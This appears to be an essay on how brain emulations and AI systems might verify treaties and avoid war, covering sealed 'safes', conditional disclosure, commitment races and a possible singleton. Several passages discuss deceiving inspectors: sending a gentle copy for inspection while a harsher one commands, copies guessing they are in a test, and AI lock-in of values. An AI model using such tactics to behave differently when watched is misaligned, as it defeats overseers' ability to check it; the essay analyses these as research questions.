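The scheme's biggest weakness is that a city could fake what the inspectors see. If ems can't tell a good simulation from reality, the city could send them into a simulated copy of itself that contained no weapons. Reading the program's code wouldn't protect the inspectors if the city secretly controlled the hardware. Both sides would have to build or check the inspectors' computers and sensors, and they would also want some outside evidence, such as heat. A city that needs pipes full of coolant would find it hard to hide the heat from a million extra computers. Stored copies of soldiers give off no heat, so a treaty that limited hardware would be easier to check than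 one that limited saved minds.

### A box that answers yes or no

Sometimes a negotiation depends on one secret. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a "safe" that would let one em convince another of a point without revealing the reasons. Each em puts a copy of itself into a sealed computer. One copy explains the secret, the other decides whether it is convincing, and the computer outputs only a yes or no and erases both copies. Hanson suggests that rulers could use safes to reassure citizens who distrust them.

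In 1904, Japan could not reveal its plan of attack without ruining it. A copy of a Russian general, kept in a safe, could have helped by studying the plan and reporting only whether Japan's chances were at least even.

Hanson's longer account, *Bits Of Secrets*, uses the example of persuading a friend to skip a party without revealing that the friend's former partner will be there. He says the secret could leak through the offer to use a safe, the length of the conversation, or any sign of which records the copies looked up. He would therefore run every safe for a standard time and hide its searches.

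One copy might also threaten the other by revealing that its original had arranged to hurt the other's original unless the answer was yes. Hanson suggests adding an independent judge who is hard to hurt and can make the safe return "void". To save money, people could bet on what each safe would return and run only a small share of the safes.

One answer from a safe can be enough to prevent a war. In an earlier example, fighting would cost A 0.10 of the prize, and A knew only that it would cost B between 0 and 0.20. A's best demand was 0.55, which carried a 25% chance of war. If A learns from a safe whether B's cost is above or below 0.10, A does best to demand 0.60 when it is above and 0.50 when it is below. B accepts in both cases, so the chance of war falls to zero.

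B would not always want to use the safe. If war would cost it 0.15, it would rather hide that and face a demand for 0.55 than prove it and face one for 0.60. But a B with a cost below 0.10 gains by proving it, so A can take a refusal as evidence that B's cost is high and demand 0.60 anyway. Economists call this unravelling, and Clifton notes that the mere possibility of proof can sometimes lead everyone to reveal what they know.

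### Revealing a secret on conditions

Unravelling can fail if the proof also reveals a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country, B, whose army may be weak or strong. B also has a weak point in one of two places, and its rival, A, doesn't know which. Suppose A would gain 0.05 by attacking the right place and lose 0.08 by attacking the wrong one. With even odds, A would lose 0.015 on average by attacking, so it holds back.

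If B lets inspectors measure its army, they will also find the army's weak point, and A will attack there. A strong B may therefore refuse inspection. If A thinks B is probably weak, A will make a harsh demand, and the strong B will fight. Both would have preferred a settlement based on B's true strength.

As a remedy, DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side bind itself to a rule that makes its actions depend on the other side's rule. B's rule might be to reveal everything if A's rule commits A to a particular settlement and to leaving the weak point alone, and otherwise to reveal nothing and punish A. They prove that rules like this can support any feasible outcome from which each side expects at least as much as it could get while the other was punishing it. Such an outcome is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own rule. These outcomes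 include efficient settlements, in which neither side could do better without making the other worse off.

The proof assumes that each side can read the other's rule, that the rules are binding, and that neither side can fake the information it reveals. It also assumes that both sides start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible situation is, and that they share a trustworthy source of random numbers in case the settlement calls for a lottery. Even then, the result doesn't determine which equilibrium the two sides will reach, and many unfair or wasteful outcomes meet the same conditions.

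Two minds can get stuck trying to predict each other. If A will reveal its secrets only after predicting that B will do the same, and B has the same rule, neither prediction ever finishes. An earlier program by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld avoids this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. With a small probability, the program cooperates without checking. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its choice. If the probability is 1%, two such programs simulate each other about a hundred levels deep, on average, before one cooperates without checking and the rest copy it.

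DiGiovanni and Clifton extended this method to games with secrets and more than two players. Players who occasionally cooperate without checking can be cheated, but they prove a limit on what the cheat can gain. If players cooperate without checking 1% of the time, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff anyone could get in the game.

They also suggest a use for copies that resembles Hanson's safe. AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what the agreed rules allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. The agents would not need an outside mediator to judge their dispute, but they would all have to trust the box.

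### Making a promise stick

Inspecting copies could help prevent broken promises as well as reveal secrets. Clifton suggests that AI systems could let rivals examine copies of them until the rivals understood the systems' commitments. Two AIs could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, an idea known as a value handshake.

Binding commitments could avert some preventive wars. In an earlier example, A expected 1.57 from attacking at once and 1.49 from waiting while B grew stronger. If B could bind itself to give A an extra 0.10 later, A could expect 1.59 from waiting. B would end up with 0.41, slightly more than the 0.39 it could expect from war.

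An em's promises would be harder to verify than a program's. If brains remain as poorly understood as Hanson assumes, nobody could tell whether an em was committed to a treaty by inspecting its code. Hanson thinks ems might read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states, but a surface thought wouldn't bind an em to act on it. Rivals would have to rely mostly on staging situations that tempt copies of the em to break its promise. If none of 1,000 independently tested copies broke it, rivals could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of copies would break it in the same situation.

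The real temptation might differ from the simulated one, or the copies might have guessed that they were in a test. Frequent simulations could reduce the second problem, because a ruler who could never be sure that a chance to betray the treaty was real would have reason to behave the same way in both cases.

### What inspection could miss

Two rivals might become able to fight before they could check each other's promises. Clifton expects this to be a danger in the early period of advanced AI, when systems might be able to start destructive conflicts but not to inspect a rival or design a more transparent successor. Rivals might also be unwilling to spend time making themselves easier to inspect. If economies doubled every three weeks and a city stopped growing for that long to rebuild its government in a form others could inspect, it would end up half the size of an equally large rival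 that kept growing.

Ems would have one advantage here, because a safe needs only copying, erasing and good computer security, and emulation would provide the first two. Good security might take longer to develop, and an insecure safe could be worse than none, because a rival who broke into it would get a copy of someone who knew the secret.

Another difficulty is that the inspected mind may not be the one in charge. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a side can share its code without proving that this code governs its behaviour. An em ruler could send a gentle copy for inspection while a harsher one commanded the army. Even an accurate copy would soon be out of date. If the ruler runs at a thousand times human speed, a copy inspected yesterday is nearly three subjective years behind. The ruler could agree to be reset regularly to the inspected state, as Shulman's monitors are, but it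 would then forget everything it had learned in office.

Minds developed separately could also have trouble coordinating. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing source code may be impractical and that the two sides' commitments may turn out to be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton raise a similar concern about neural networks, whose commitments may be hidden in millions of numbers. Em cities should have less trouble because their minds all come from human brains and many belong to the same clans.

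A very complex society's willingness to fight may be impossible to summarize briefly. Clifton suggests that the only way to measure it might be to simulate what the society would do in many situations, which would take a lot of computing power. He also warns that partial improvements could make matters worse. For example, a city that gets better at proving it will carry out its threats may make more of them.

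### Demands that clash

Even with perfect transparency, two sides could make incompatible commitments. Suppose two evenly matched cities dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.10 in a war, so war is worth 0.40 to each. Each can stay flexible or bind itself to fight unless it gets 0.58 of the prize. If both stay flexible, they split the prize equally. If only one binds itself, the other gives in and takes 0.42, which is better than war. If both bind themselves, they fight, because they can't both get 0.58.

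Each city has to choose whether to bind itself before it learns what the other has done. It gains 0.08 by binding itself if the other stays flexible, and loses 0.02 if the other has bound itself too. It should bind itself unless it thinks the other is more than 80% likely to do the same. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each binds itself 80% of the time, and they go to war 64% of the time, even though neither hides its strength and both keep their word.

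If one city could bind itself first and prove it, the other would give in, so both would want to hurry. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants to be the first to throw out the steering wheel. Close monitoring might reveal a dangerous commitment before it was complete. But it would also give each city more reason to commit, because the other could see that it had done so. Transparency could therefore either slow the race or speed it up.

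*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes what might happen before two AIs, Alice and Bob, know each other's commitments. Each can bind itself to part of a bargaining strategy, spend longer thinking, or open and close the channels through which it learns what the other has committed to. Alice might close hers because if Bob knows she can't hear his threats, he gains nothing by making them early. But Bob may close his channel for the same reason, and they could then commit to demands that add up to more than the prize.

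In the model, conflict is possible even though every commitment is fully believable and nobody has private information in Fearon's sense. The two sides need not settle into an equilibrium or predict each other accurately. The model describes the choices they face but doesn't estimate how often they would fight.

Conditional promises could reduce the danger. In his post on AGI conflict, Clifton suggests a backup rule: if two sides' demands clash, they bargain again, with a further round if that fails. In the example above, both cities could demand 0.58 but agree to split the prize equally if the demands conflicted. Each city would then have even less to lose by demanding a lot, so the backup would have to treat a city that made a high demand no better than one that didn't.

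In a comment on the 2026 model, a reader proposes punishments milder than war. If two sides each demand 51% of a pie, each could destroy a little of the other's share. Under the reader's rule, each side ends up with 47%, so they waste only 6% of the pie.

Sides that agree on the odds could also simulate the war. Clifton's 2020 agenda describes two countries with a war simulator that they both trust. They run it once and the winner gets the territory, so each side has the same chance as in a real war, without the destruction. Em cities could put copies of their own generals in the simulation. As with drawing lots, the loser would still have to honour the result.

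Em negotiators might clash less often than strangers would if the same few clans supplied diplomats to every city. Each negotiator could predict a copy of herself quite well, and both might think of the same compromise, though they might also think of the same bold threat.

### One power at the top

If two states can check compliance with a treaty, others could join it. Shulman suggests that by adding more superorganisms to the inspection teams, states could eventually create a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent internal or external threats to its existence and supremacy, and it controls major matters such as taxation and the division of territory.

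A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine that most residents hardly notice. Its members could pursue very different aims, as people do in a liberal democracy. A power could also create one by conquest if it gained a large enough lead in technology to stop the others from catching up. Bostrom adds that no government would be needed if everyone came to share basic values, or if a moral code spread because those who followed it favoured one another.

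There could be no war between great powers under a singleton, because there would be no second power to fight. Arms races, which are expensive even when nobody fights, would end too. Clifton agrees that conflict should be less likely once a single actor is dominant. The transition could be the most dangerous part, because states that expected to lose their independence would have a reason for preventive war. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force, or trying to stop one from forming, could be harmful.

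Shulman thinks ems would want a singleton for another reason. Under intense competition, a clan might have to accept changes to its minds that made them more productive but also more likely to go insane or lose their values. A singleton could ban such changes everywhere.

The same powers could support a tyranny, with copies of one loyal mind watching and policing everyone else. Shulman calls the possible result "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He counts it as an existential risk, which Bostrom defines to include permanent and drastic losses of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

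Today a badly governed state may lose a war, fall behind its rivals or see its people leave for somewhere better. Bostrom points out that none of these could correct a singleton that went bad. An em dictator also would not have to die of old age. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* adds that designers might be able to make AI pursue a chosen goal more single-mindedly than humans do, which could also help keep a set of values in place for a long time.

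A permanent government would still be hard to achieve. If a government of ems running at a thousand times human speed had a 1% chance of falling in each subjective year, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting one calendar year. For an even chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be about 0.07% per subjective year. Resetting the police might remove some causes of collapse, such as mutiny, but it would also stop the police from learning to deal with new ones.

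Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, states and international organisations, and notes that better surveillance and lie detection could help it continue, while cryptography might work against it.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that even if emulation made the benefits of shared values outweigh their drawbacks, this would only show that organisations should be somewhat larger than they are now, not that one should cover the whole world. He sees "no coordinate-by-values free lunch". In *The Age of Em*, he adds that global rules on copying would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

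His objection to shared values is less of a problem for the inspection teams, because two cities with opposite aims could still use them to count each other's computers. His point about surveillance is a bigger problem, but how big depends on what the treaty covers. Watching every mind for illegal copying would be far harder than watching a few large cities for new hardware or signs of an attack. A treaty limited to hardware and attacks therefore seems much easier to reach than a singleton, though it would leave each city with an army.
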